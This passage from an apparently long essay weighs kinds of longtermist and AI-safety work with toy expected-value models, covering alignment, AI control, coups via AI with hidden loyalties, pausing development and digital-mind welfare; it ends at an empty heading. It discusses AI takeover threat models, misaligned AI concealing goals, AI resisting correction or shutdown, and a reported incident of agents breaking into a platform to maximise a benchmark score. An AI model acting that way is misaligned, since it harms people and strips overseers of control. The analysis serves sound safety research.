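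Survival-focused work must then be justified by the present lives it saves. Kruus tests this on a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in which spending $250 billion on health systems reduces this century's risk of extinction from biological catastrophes by 1% of its current level. With 10^16 future life-years at stake, the cost per life-year ranges from about 13 cents to $1,600. Five of the six estimates are below $100, which is roughly the cost per life-year for the top charities of the evaluator GiveWell. If we count only eight billion people with 50 years each, 4 × 10^11 life-years are at stake. Kruus reports that the cost then rises to between $32 and about $395,000, with only one estimate below $100.

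The increase should be larger. The stake is 25,000 times smaller, so every cost should be 25,000 times higher. The estimates would then range from about $3,100 to $39 million, with none near $100. The formula gives Kruus's figures if the reduction in risk is 0.99 instead of 0.01.

The error matters most for weak cluelessness, where we know a little about the distant future. Kruus finds that four of the six estimates are below $100 as long as the future has a 50.1% chance of being net positive, and concludes that the case for reducing extinction risk is quite robust. With the reduction corrected to 0.01, that chance must be about 81% in the same model. (The model spreads futures evenly between all life-years being good and all being bad, so a chance *p* of a positive future is worth (2*p* − 1) × 5 × 10^15 life-years. The fourth-cheapest estimate needs about 3.1 × 10^15 life-years to fall below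 $100.) If the future were a hundred times larger, 50.3% would be enough. Kruus is therefore right that the answer depends heavily on how many lives the future will contain.

Strong cluelessness relies on a perfect symmetry between good and bad futures, which is hard to defend. People are bad at predicting particular events, but that doesn't make future agents as likely to seek misery as happiness. Agents mostly pursue what they think is good, which is a reason to expect more good than bad. Suffering may take fewer resources to create than happiness, which is a reason to expect the reverse. Someone who can't say which consideration is stronger has no reason to think that they cancel exactly. A set of probabilities describes this person's uncertainty better than even odds do, and it leaves open that survival could do great good or great harm.

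Even so, Kruus notes an argument by Greaves and MacAskill that some long-term work is worthwhile whether or not the future is better than nothing. If AI locks in a civilisation that will last a very long time with or without this work, improving that civilisation is worthwhile even if it starts out worse than nothing.

### Where our best guesses come from

Most people who work on existential risk have a best guess that survival is good. Buhler (2025), in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, asks why anyone should trust it. Two well-informed people could consider every known argument, including those about aliens and about considerations we may have missed, and still disagree because they can only weigh the arguments by intuition, and their intuitions differ. Evolution may have favoured people who felt that having more descendants is good, whether or not a larger future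 would be good. If so, that feeling is poor evidence that survival is good.

Buhler points out that this doesn't support pessimism, because a reason to distrust one belief isn't a reason to hold the opposite one. The evolutionary story is also speculative. One commenter objected that evolution selected for having sex and caring for children, which require no opinion about the distant future, and that many people feel neutral about creating extra happy lives. One could just as easily speculate that evolution favoured pessimists because they noticed danger sooner. Another commenter argued that nearly every belief depends on judgement calls, so refusing to rely on them would lead to doubting everything. Buhler asks only whether these particular judgements are reliable, and nobody has a track record of judging the value of civilisations over millions of years.

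### Consequences that nobody has thought of

Putting a range on each probability still assumes that we know what the possibilities are. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that we have never thought of many of the important ones, and that our descriptions of the rest are too vague to evaluate. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both an AI that turns everything into paperclips and one that leaves humans a hundredth of the reachable universe. The possibilities we think of are also probably a biased sample, because people notice ideas that interest them or make their plans look good.

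DiGiovanni applies the unanimity rule to AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. The numbers are deliberately made up, on a scale where values can exceed 1. Suppose control work makes a future run by rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely. Of those 2 points, 1 goes to a future run by benevolent humans, 0.1 to one run by malevolent humans, and 0.9 to everything else. Suppose also that the rogue AI's future is worth 0.7, the benevolent humans' future 2, the malevolent humans' future −0.2, and everything else 0. The work then raises expected value by 0.0058. If the benevolent humans' future is worth only 0.2, perhaps because they lock in their values without much thought, the work lowers expected value by 0.0122.

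A project can also fail to have its intended effect. Control work might make AI companies complacent, which would make a takeover more likely, or it might intensify a race that ends in war. DiGiovanni therefore separates two requirements. Preventing the target outcome has to be good, and the project has to prevent it without causing something worse. The running example assumed that the second requirement was met.

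In *Cluelessness*, a later summary, DiGiovanni (2026) extends the conclusion to every pair of actions, arguing that nobody who cares impartially about all consequences has a justified reason to prefer either one. We would still have other reasons to act, such as honesty, compassion and obligations to people we know. Someone might also set aside the consequences they are clueless about and act on the rest, which DiGiovanni thinks would arguably favour helping people in the near term.

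People often reply that unknown consequences are as likely to be good as bad, so we can ignore them. DiGiovanni answers that discovering one new consideration should change what we expect of those still undiscovered, so the unknowns don't stay balanced. Others reply that we have to choose something anyway, which is true but gives no reason to choose one grant over another.

Elliott Thornley took a different approach during EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). Suppose a claim might have a probability below 1% or above 99%, and you can save 100 people if it is true, save 100 people if it is false, or save one person for certain. Neither bet beats the certain rescue at every probability, so the unanimity rule seems to permit saving just one person. But, as with Raiffa's coin, tossing a coin to choose between the bets saves 50 people on average whatever the probability. Thornley shows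 that if no probability in the set makes an option the best, some random mixture of the other options beats it at every probability in the set.

In the running example, this test rules out two of the four options. Doing nothing and survival-focused work, which removes near-zero risk, are never best, so only upside and downside work remain. If upside work moved just 3 points, survival-focused work would be best when bad futures are rare and mild, so it would pass too. The test's weakness is that an option can pass by being best at one probability even if it is terrible at all the others.

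### Who decides what goes in the set

If a single probability is arbitrary, so are the limits of a range. Suppose the bad future is worth −1 and nobody can put its share more precisely than between 2% and some upper limit. Nobody can defend choosing 12% over 11% as that limit, but the choice changes the result. With a limit of 11%, *F* is positive throughout the range, and the unanimity rule favours removing near-zero risk over doing nothing. With a limit of 12%, *F* can be slightly negative, and the rule doesn't rank the two options.

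DiGiovanni accepts that the ranges are arbitrary but replies that a single number would be more arbitrary. That is a good reason to report a range, but it doesn't show that a large decision should depend on where the range ends. It is also unclear when our understanding becomes too vague to support a best guess. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, another of Buhler's essays, suggests starting with an easy case, such as a button that would certainly cause a catastrophe, and adding realistic complications one at a time to see where a justified preference becomes arbitrary. DiGiovanni says this happens when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about details, but people can disagree about which choices are arbitrary.

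Maxmin has a worse problem, because its result depends on the most frightening possibility anyone adds, even if everyone finds it barely credible. Suppose someone adds a 30% share for a bad future worth −9. In the worst case, removing near-zero risk then loses 0.52, while halving the bad share gains 1.09. Someone can always add a worse possibility, and a different one could reverse the ranking. For example, if research on threats might teach people how to make them, someone could add a case in which downside work doubles the bad share, and maxmin would then reject downside work.

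The Hurwicz rule reduces this problem but doesn't solve it, since it also depends only on the two extremes. A funder who uses any of these rules therefore needs a standard for leaving possibilities out, such as requiring a plausible account of how each one would come about. Applying that standard takes judgement, which the rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Leaving the decision to wiser successors

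Ambiguity might itself seem to be a reason to survive, since better-informed descendants could still call the future off, whereas extinction is permanent.

Buhler examines this argument in *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* The argument assumes that our descendants will reach the correct verdict and act on it. It also assumes that the good we make possible if they approve of the future exceeds the harm we cause if they don't. Buhler argues that accepting these assumptions takes more judgement calls, so the argument doesn't avoid the original problem.

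Learning first is also surprisingly hard to justify under the unanimity rule. Suppose that without further study you would make a grant that might do good or harm, and that after studying you would make one that beats doing nothing at every probability. DiGiovanni points out that the rule gives you no reason to study, because the second grant needn't beat the first at every probability. *The Learning Trap* uses simulated agents to challenge this kind of caution. In its simulations, exploring unfamiliar options and then using the best one can beat sticking to what is familiar, given enough time. A critic replied that nobody knows how much time we have, and that exploring can do harm along the way.

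Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option is worth little because the right people probably won't be in charge when it matters. In the running example, its value depends on how often wise people would be in charge of the bad futures. In the worst case in the set, 30% of surviving futures are bad and each is worth −1. Suppose wise people are in charge in 60% of surviving futures and can replace a bad future with an empty one worth 0. If they were as likely to be in charge of bad futures as of any others, they would replace 60% of the bad ones, and *F* would rise from −0.19 to −0.01, making survival nearly neutral.

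But wise people would prevent most bad futures from arising. Suppose that only 2% of the futures they run turn out badly, compared with 72% of the rest. The overall share is still 30%, since 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.3, but wise people run only 4% of the bad futures. Calling those off raises *F* by 0.012, to about −0.18. Even people who want to stop may be unable to if someone else is extorting them.

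The option is worth more if well-meaning people could create a terrible future by mistake, such as by running vast numbers of digital minds that seem content but are in pain. Even then, people who discovered the mistake would probably correct it and carry on.

It would help much more to make it likelier that wise people are in charge to begin with, which takes work on the future's quality, not just on survival. In the same example, raising that chance from 60% to 70% cuts the chance of a bad future from 30% to 23%. If the great future keeps its 10% chance, *F* rises by about 0.07, roughly six times the value of the option to call things off.

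## What each kind of safety work does to good and bad futures

Real safety work usually changes the chances of several futures at once, sometimes in opposite directions, whereas each project in the running example only moved probability from one future to another. A method that makes AI systems obey their owners lowers the chance of an AI takeover, but it could also give a would-be dictator a more obedient army. So before using any of the calculations above, a funder needs to know which futures a kind of work makes more likely and how it could go wrong.

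### Alignment and who holds power afterwards

Researchers use "alignment" for several aims. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) calls one of them takeover avoidance. In this sense, an AI system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The fear is that a system smarter than its developers would hide such a goal until nobody could interfere.

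MacAskill distinguishes three main approaches. Value-alignment makes the AI want to do good things. Corrigibility makes it accept correction, so that some humans can stop it. Control relies on outside safeguards, such as other AI systems that check its actions and report anything suspicious.

The basic argument for expecting alignment to work is that an AI that robustly wanted to protect people from harm would not wipe them out. But *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats this success as one half of a dilemma. If a very capable AI pursues its owners' goals, the owners have more power than anyone has ever had, and plausibly "no human can be trusted with that amount of power". Corrigibility and control make this danger worse than value-alignment does, because they leave every decision to whoever can correct the system or switch it off.

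Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups at Forethought, thinks alignment research adds less to the danger than this suggests. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), he points out that a president who wrongly believed the army's AI to be loyal could stage a coup with it anyway. Alignment would then determine who ruled afterwards, with the president staying in power if it had succeeded and the AI eventually taking over if it had failed. Solving alignment would make a coup more likely only if everyone would otherwise know it was unsolved, because no sensible president would arm a system known to be disloyal.

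### Would human rule be better than AI rule?

Davidson leaves open which of these rulers would be worse. Even a selfish human ruler would probably value some of what other people value, such as friendship and beauty, and might have little use for most of the universe. An AI with unrelated goals would share none of those values and would not care about any suffering it caused.

On the other hand, people who seize absolute power are more ruthless than most, and some may be cruel or fanatical, which an AI with unrelated goals would not be. An AI that escaped its developers' control might also keep some of the consideration for others that they tried to teach it. MacAskill describes an AI that cares about humanity a little, takes over without violence and leaves people a flourishing society on Earth while it uses the rest of space. But he adds that developers who failed badly enough to allow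 a takeover would probably also have failed to give the AI good values.

The next table splits the running example by who ends up in charge. The split is invented, but the totals are still 8% great, 64% mediocre, 20% near zero and 8% bad. For simplicity, every near-zero future comes from an AI takeover.

| Who holds power | Great | Mediocre | Near zero | Bad | Total | Average value if bad is −0.2 | Average value if bad is −2 |
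| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many people | 7% | 46% | 0% | 2% | 55% | +0.136 | +0.071 |
| One person or a small group | 1% | 12% | 0% | 3% | 16% | +0.050 | −0.288 |
| AI | 0% | 6% | 20% | 3% | 29% | −0.010 | −0.197 |

Human takeover is better than AI takeover if the bad future is worth −0.2, worse if it is worth −2, and equally good if it is worth about −0.92. The ranking changes because 3 in 16 human takeovers lead to a bad future, compared with 3 in 29 AI takeovers. Most AI takeovers lead to a worthless future instead. Someone who thinks human rulers would rarely be cruel, or that AI systems would cause a lot of suffering as a by-product, would choose other numbers and might prefer human rule however bad the bad future was.

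Suppose that alignment research lowers the probability of AI takeover by ten percentage points. If all ten points go to futures where many people share power, the bad future becomes 0.7 points less likely. Expected value rises by 0.015 if the bad future is worth −0.2, and by 0.027 if it is worth −2. If all ten points go to human takeovers instead, the bad future becomes 0.8 points more likely. Expected value still rises by 0.006 at −0.2, but it falls by 0.009 at −2. Even at −2, alignment research does more good than harm as long as fewer than about three quarters of the AI takeovers it prevents become human takeovers.

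### Why a downside-focused funder may still want alignment

The advocate of suffering-focused ethics who put the threshold for a downside-focused view at a weight of about 100 still thinks alignment work is probably worthwhile. They argue that preventing an AI takeover mostly changes who settles space, whereas preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone makes space settlement more likely.

If someone other than a misaligned AI settled space, even a modest concern for suffering would lead them to cause much less of it. They could run fewer or less detailed simulations, and accept slightly less efficient software if it was happier. An AI indifferent to suffering would not make these sacrifices. With the numbers in the table, even someone who cared only about avoiding the bad future would favour alignment as long as fewer than 44% of the prevented AI takeovers became human takeovers.

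The same advocate rates alignment research that ignores the worst outcomes as roughly neutral or slightly positive, and research that takes care to avoid them as strongly positive.

### Guarding against near misses

Much of that care concerns near misses, in which an AI has goals close to ours but with a disastrous mistake. Suppose each near miss is worth −2 and the other futures that alignment work rescues average 0.10. The work stops being beneficial once near misses make up slightly under 5% of the rescued futures. If each near miss is worth only −0.2, that threshold rises to a third.

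Developers can reduce the danger by not trying to write a full account of human values into early systems. An AI with a limited task, such as helping to keep the peace while people decide what to do next, doesn't need a goal about which minds to create, so its developers can't get that goal wrong. Corrigibility helps because it gives people more time to notice mistakes. Developers can also train a system on what an overseer would approve of after long thought, instead of on the overseer's first reaction.

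Another option is to give the AI a good way of reasoning about ethics rather than a fixed list of values. MacAskill thinks this is easier to get right. An AI with a slightly wrong method of moral reasoning may correct it, while an AI with slightly wrong values will probably try to keep them.

These precautions may have drawbacks. An AI with modest goals won't bring about a great future by itself, and a corrigible one will also accept changes from a tyrant who gains access to it. An AI that revises its own values could reach conclusions its developers would hate. The benefit of the precautions is also unclear, since nobody knows how often near misses would be catastrophic.

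### Shaping what AI systems value

Work on the values and character of AI systems could help whether or not humans stay in charge. If humans do, they will probably rely heavily on AI advice. MacAskill compares a president surrounded by advisers of good character with one surrounded by yes-men, and hopes that AI advisers would push back when a user's aims were narrow or unwise. If AI takes over, or carries on alone after a pandemic kills everyone, its values determine whether it makes paperclips, tortures simulations of its enemies or builds a flourishing civilisation.

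Developers already do some of this work. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) includes guidance for Claude that mentions two major risk factors for a global catastrophe: AI with worse goals than more careful development would have produced, and AI that serves "some narrow class of people". These correspond roughly to AI takeover and human takeover. Under this guidance, Claude should also consider that imperfect training or malicious people may have corrupted its reasoning.

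Writing down the values a model should have isn't evidence that it has them, particularly in situations unlike its training. Firm moral views also conflict with corrigibility, because they give an AI a reason to resist people it thinks are wrong. This resistance could stop a dictator if the AI's views are good, but it could also stop anyone from fixing those views if they are bad.

MacAskill doubts that companies will build AI systems that are morally uncertain and try to work out what is good. Companies want predictable products that don't say anything controversial, and fear of losing control makes them more cautious still. Because companies have the least reason to pursue this kind of value-alignment, it may be where outside funding is needed most.

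### Preventing coups and permanent autocracy

Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people. Davidson told AXRP about a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular it handed power back to a more democratic one. Advanced AI could remove this check by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate.

The three main dangers are that AI systems could be loyal to one leader instead of to an institution, that they could have hidden loyalties, and that a small group could have sole access to the most capable systems. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10% of military AI secretly obeyed the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

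MacAskill suggests requiring AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, testing it for hidden loyalties, and limiting even senior executives' access to it. Governments could also buy military AI from several suppliers and have more than one branch oversee it.

The best argument for expecting such measures to work is that they copy an existing safeguard. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, partly because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect one another to be. Military AI that follows the law would preserve that expectation after robots replaced the soldiers. Existing safeguards have worked less well against elected leaders who remove the limits on their power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Such a leader could change the laws that the AI follows.

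In the table above, moving five percentage points of probability from rule by a small group to shared power makes the bad future 0.8 points less likely and the great one 0.3 points more likely. The gain in expected value is 0.004 if the bad future is worth −0.2, and 0.018 if it is worth −2. The true gain may be larger, because people who stage a coup with AI have to trust systems that few others can check. If those systems are misaligned, the coup may end in an AI takeover.

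Some ways of preventing autocracy could backfire. Helping democracies build AI faster, so that autocracies don't dominate, might intensify an arms race. There is also an argument for concentrating power. In the toy model where five factors multiply together, the average value rises from about 0.03 to about 0.17 if one decision-maker gets all five equally right or equally wrong. MacAskill finds this argument intriguing but treats it with caution because centralised power has such a terrible record.

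However, the lowest value that model can give a future is zero, even when a ruler gets everything wrong. If rulers can produce futures worse than nothing, the loss from all the factors going wrong together could be larger than the gain from them all going right together.

### Slowing or pausing AI development

Slower progress would give people more time for every other kind of work on this list. Support for it is no longer limited to outside critics. By mid-September 2026, Anthropic had called for slower AI development, and the leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft had made similar calls, according to Holmes, in *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?*

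The universe will remain usable for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades in settling it would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible value. Even a small improvement in the odds of a good outcome would more than make up for that loss. People alive today could lose much more from a delay, because some of them would die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured.

It is less clear whether governments could agree to slow down. A country that keeps its promise could fall behind one that secretly breaks it, and progress in software is hard to police. MacAskill still thinks most leaders would want to avoid an economy that doubled every six months, since they could lose their own positions in the upheaval. Rivals would probably also discover any cheating and respond to it. And if AI creates enormous wealth, a guaranteed 80% of it is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and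 a 20% chance of nothing.

The practical options include mandatory safety tests for AI that helps develop other AI, limits on how many chips and power stations countries build each year, and rules that keep humans involved in research. A leading country could also decline to pool its companies' chips, since pooling them would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs.

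Slowing down safely is easiest with a large lead, and the greatest danger is that a country or project with such a lead could also take over. MacAskill therefore prefers plans in which several companies within one country, several democracies, or the whole world share the lead. A pause also doesn't ensure that anyone uses the time well. If safety researchers learn little while a would-be autocrat tightens control over the army, the odds of a good future could be worse after the pause than before it.

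### Welfare protections for digital minds

Nearly all future minds may be digital, and the first rules about how to treat them could last. Once companies are used to owning AI systems outright and profiting from their work, they will resist giving that up. MacAskill separates welfare rights, such as a right not to suffer or a right to be switched off on request, from economic and political rights, such as the rights to own property and vote.

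Welfare rights make the bad future less likely by limiting what owners can do to digital workers. They may also make AI systems safer, because a system that is treated decently has less to gain from taking over. Paying AI systems for their work would also slow AI development by making it more expensive.

Political rights are riskier than welfare rights, since digital minds could soon outvote humans. But welfare rights could also do harm if they protected the wrong thing, for example by guaranteeing an AI continued existence when its life was miserable. And if only some countries adopted them, AI development might move to countries that hadn't.

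### The dispute over model welfare and control

In late 2026, two large AI companies publicly disagreed about whether such protections are safe. Anthropic had taken the possibility of conscious AI more seriously than its rivals. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic had an internal team studying the question and that other labs did not.

In October, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules on abusive behaviour toward its models, effective 12 November. The rules ban only "sustained and needless" abuse or cruelty, as quoted in Shanklin's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026). They still allow ordinary frustration, pushback and research on the models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), and Claude may end extreme conversations in some products. Under Anthropic's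 *Usage Policy* (2026), people who break the rules may get a warning or lose access.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's development of AI models, thinks this approach is a serious mistake. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he argues that AI systems are not conscious and that consciousness may require a living body. He also accuses Anthropic of circular reasoning, because it trains Claude on a constitution that describes the model's moral status as uncertain, and Claude then expresses the same uncertainty. People may take this as a sign of an inner life, he argues, though it only reflects the training.

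His main worry is that people will find it extremely hard to control AI that is more capable than they are, and perhaps impossible if the AI believes it has rights. In a later interview, covered in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he called protecting models' welfare "very dangerous" and said Microsoft would not do it while he was there. He also objected to Anthropic telling Claude that it can act as a conscientious objector.

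The point about circular reasoning is a good one, but it applies equally to a model trained to deny having feelings. Neither model's statements are good evidence about what it feels, so the uncertainty remains. Suleyman himself accepts that the science of consciousness isn't settled.

Developers could test the claim about control by training two models that differ only in whether the training material discusses the model's welfare, then comparing how often each resists shutdown or hides its actions. Suleyman's most striking example doesn't establish whether the claim is true. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were trying to maximise a benchmark score worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Suleyman asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that humans had wronged them. That belief might well make things worse, but the incident mainly shows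 that AI can be very hard to control when it is only trying to maximise a score.

Suleyman and MacAskill make opposite predictions about welfare protections, but they may be thinking of different policies. Telling a model that it deserves freedom could give it a reason to rebel, while stopping people from mistreating it could remove one. Anthropic's ban is closer to the second policy because it is a rule for users. But the two are hard to separate completely, because a model can learn about such rules from public documents and may conclude that it deserves freedom.

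In the running example, suppose welfare protections lower the bad future's share of surviving futures from 10% to 9% and raise the mediocre future's share by the same amount. They then do more good than harm unless they lower the chance of survival by about two percentage points or more. That threshold is lower if losing control could lead to a bad future as well as a worthless one.

Anthropic's ban probably has a much smaller effect than this in either direction. The greater danger to digital minds is that miserable ones could be profitable, and a rule against pointless cruelty doesn't address that. In the long term, the ban may matter mainly as a precedent.

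### Avoiding threats and destructive conflict

Work on conflict between AI systems is meant to stop them from carrying out threats when bargaining fails. Safe Pareto improvements are one approach. Suppose that two AI systems claim the same star system and each threatens to destroy something the other values. There is a 5% chance that neither backs down, in which case each loses 20 units. If they agree in advance to settle such a deadlock in a way that means each loses only 5 units, each is better off by 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 units on average.

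This work is attractive because it doesn't depend on giving AI good values. Two systems with worthless goals would still both prefer to avoid the loss. The work also becomes more important if alignment succeeds, because enemies could blackmail an AI that cares about people by threatening to make people suffer, which wouldn't work on an AI that cares only about paperclips.

The calculation assumes that the agreement doesn't change how the systems bargain. If a deadlock does less damage, each system has less reason to back down, so the agreement has to preserve their incentives to compromise. It could also harm those who had no part in the negotiations. For example, two AIs might avoid a war and then fill the star system with miserable workers. Researchers may also have to keep some results private to avoid spreading dangerous methods.

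### Governing space

Rules about space affect both who holds power and how much good or bad the future can contain. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a company or country that claimed most of it could outgrow everyone else without fighting a war. Almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie even further away. MacAskill expects that, by default, whoever reaches them first will keep what they take.

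He suggests delaying large-scale settlement, or requiring international agreement for claims beyond the solar system. Rules could also limit what owners do with their resources, for example by forbidding them to create beings that suffer terribly. Such a ban would directly reduce the suffering in bad futures, if someone could enforce it across interstellar distances.

Few people work on these questions, and most governments think rapid settlement is too far off to discuss, so someone might get a useful clause into a treaty without much opposition. As a precedent for temporary rules, MacAskill cites Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

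Temporary rules can lead to an expensive struggle for influence each time they come up for renewal. Restrictions may also hold back only the countries that obey them, leaving more resources for the others. A permanent ban would be a much bigger gamble than a delay. If value grows with resources, a ban would bring the value of every future close to zero, which would be an improvement only if *F* were negative.

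### Effects on the four outcomes

The table gives the most likely direction of each effect if the work goes as intended, along with the main exceptions.

| Kind of work | Great | Mediocre | Near zero | Bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical alignment | More likely | More likely | Much less likely | Less likely if many people share power; possibly more likely if a few seize it |
| Guarding against near misses | Possibly less likely, if AI has only modest goals | More likely | Little change | Less likely |
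| Shaping AI values and character | More likely | More likely | Less likely, unless the AI resists correction | Less likely, apart from near misses |
| Preventing coups and autocracy | More likely | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely, unless it speeds up a race | Less likely |
| Slowing or pausing development | More likely if people use the time well | More likely | Less likely | Less likely, unless one group gains a lasting lead |
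| Welfare protections for digital minds | Slightly more likely | More likely | More likely if they make AI harder to control | Less likely |
| Avoiding threats and conflict | Slightly more likely | More likely | Little change | Less likely, unless the research spreads dangerous methods |
| Governing space | More likely if rules are fair and flexible; less likely under a permanent ban | More likely; less likely under a permanent ban | Little change; much more likely under a permanent ban | Less likely if someone can enforce the rules |

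## Dividing effort between the kinds of work

A funder who has chosen a suffering weight, an attitude to risk and a way of handling unknown probabilities must then use them to divide a budget. The table shows how each choice affected the running example. Its last column uses the worst case in the range for ambiguity, where the bad future has a 30% share and a value of −1.

| Change | Expected value | *w* = 3 | *k* = 2 | Worst case |
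| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove all near-zero risk (survival-focused) | +0.020 | +0.012 | +0.010 | −0.038 |
| Halve the bad future's share (downside) | +0.010 | +0.026 | +0.018 | +0.126 |
| Move 5 points from mediocre to great (upside) | +0.030 | +0.030 | +0.006 | +0.030 |

No two kinds of work keep the same order in all four columns. Survival-focused work ranks below upside work except under risk aversion, and below downside work except by plain expected value. It never ranks first, and it is the only kind that ever does harm.

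The first of these depends on the example's assumption of a fairly safe world. If *S* were 50% instead of 80%, removing all near-zero risk would gain 0.05 by expected value, and upside work would gain only 0.019. The table also leaves out cost. It compares eliminating a whole category of risk with moving five percentage points, and nobody has shown that the same amount of money could achieve either.

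### What one more dollar buys

People who compare causes often split the good done by an extra dollar into three factors. Scale is the good that comes from solving a given percentage of a problem. Tractability is the percentage that gets solved when resources grow by a given percentage. Neglectedness is the percentage by which the extra dollar increases resources. A million dollars doubles the funding of a field that has a million but adds only 0.1% to a field that has a billion, so extra money can do more good in a neglected field even if its problem is much harder to solve.

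This way of multiplying fits best if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources achieves about as much as the last. Suppose a typical problem gets 10% closer to solved with each doubling. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to make the same progress. One ten times easier would be almost solved after a single doubling. Forethought uses this reasoning to argue that most problems that look tractable at all are within a factor of 100 of one another in tractability.

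In the same essay, MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, after adjusting for the quality of the money and labour. They also guess that it is 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel. That would leave the difference in scale, which was 36-fold with *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%.

Neglectedness and tractability could "roughly cancel" and still differ by a factor of ten, though. If flourishing is 10 times more neglected and 100 times less tractable, its 36-fold advantage shrinks to 3.6. For someone who starts with *S* at 65% and *F* at 50%, the 1.9-fold advantage in scale becomes a fivefold disadvantage.

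Most people badly want to stay alive. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Much of that money could become available once the danger is obvious. MacAskill sees far less latent desire to prevent people thousands of years from now from making a subtle moral mistake, so work on preventing such mistakes will probably stay neglected.

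But the same fact counts against tractability, because it is easier to tell people that something they care about is in danger than to make them care about something new.

### Can anyone steer the future on purpose?

MacAskill and Trammell say that if their case for flourishing fails, it probably fails on tractability. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research without permission, whereas rules about digital minds or distant galaxies need governments, often many of them. Some people will also oppose such rules, for instance because they profit from AI systems that have no rights.

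During *Existential Choices Debate Week* in March 2025, Davidmanheim made a broader objection in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*: we know roughly where existential risks come from, and we can at least try not to cause them. If we survive, the possible futures are open-ended, and most attempts to improve them would help in some and hurt in others. We also have very little historical evidence about how to guide a civilisation over thousands of years.

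Tyler John replied that AI could change this, because if we can build powerful AI agents with stable and well-understood goals, our choice of goals would determine what happens for a very long time. Derek Shiller agreed, arguing more generally that technology may help people design institutions that sustain themselves, whereas past attempts faded because people changed and accidents intervened. Davidmanheim answered that John's point is a reason to invest in alignment, which most people would consider closer to preventing existential risk.

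Another commenter, Nick Laing, listed successful efforts to improve the future, including the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage and bans on poison gas. Nearly all of them worked by changing a particular law or norm at the time.

That list suggests the objection is strong against projects like a campaign to make distant generations wiser, where it is very hard to say how the project would work or how anyone would notice if it failed. A rule that military AI must pass tests for hidden loyalties is much more like a ban on poison gas, because it has a definite target and people can check whether it is in force. Many downside projects and some upside ones are like this too. The worry that a project could help in some futures and hurt in others also applies to survival-focused work, as the last column of the table shows.

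MacAskill and Trammell's best reason for optimism is the history of AI safety. A decade ago there was almost nowhere to work or donate outside two institutes, and they were very sceptical that the field could make progress. There are now dozens of organisations. This is encouraging, but it is one success, and people tend to forget the fields that never became tractable. It is a better reason to spend enough to find out whether the work is tractable than to spend a great deal on it.

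### Work that may arrive too late

AI safety took many years to grow into a field that could absorb large grants. If superintelligent AI arrives before a newer field can do the same, most of the money spent on it will be wasted. Forethought accepts this and thinks work on flourishing compares better if human-level AI is at least three years away.

The median respondent in a February 2026 survey of existential-risk leaders put the chance of AI that could automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2033. On those figures, a project that starts now and takes five years to mature has about a two-thirds chance of being ready before such AI arrives. If the project is worthless when late, its expected value falls by about a third. For someone who thinks such AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2029, the value falls by more than half.

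Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much good an extra unit of effort does in worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Work against AI takeover seems to matter most if full automation is 2 to 10 years away. People who can start at once should focus on the near end of that range, because there would be too little time to train anyone else. Funders should focus on the far end, because the field can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a very short period. Work that improves futures without a takeover matters most if full automation is more than 10 years away, because we are then more likely to have avoided a takeover.

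Mia Taylor and MacAskill also estimated how good the future would be without a takeover. They multiplied the chances of avoiding several failures, such as extreme concentration of power.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

They warn that they could easily have reached a different order on another day. The model also scores every failure as zero. MacAskill puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 20% in the 2027 case. If such futures averaged −0.288, as rule by a small group did in the running example when the bad future was valued at −2, the 2027 estimate would fall from 0.044 to about −0.013. The 2035 estimate would stay positive, at 0.029. Preventing an AI takeover in 2027 could still be worthwhile, because AI rule might be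 worse, but much of the value of doing so would depend on also preventing a coup.

Funders could also save their money instead of spending it now. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) discusses using philanthropic money to buy AI labour once AI is doing most research. This would suit questions that need a lot of thinking, such as how to tell whether a digital mind is suffering. It is much less suited to preventing coups or shaping first-generation laws, since money still unspent when someone seizes power can no longer help prevent it.

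### Who has the money and the people

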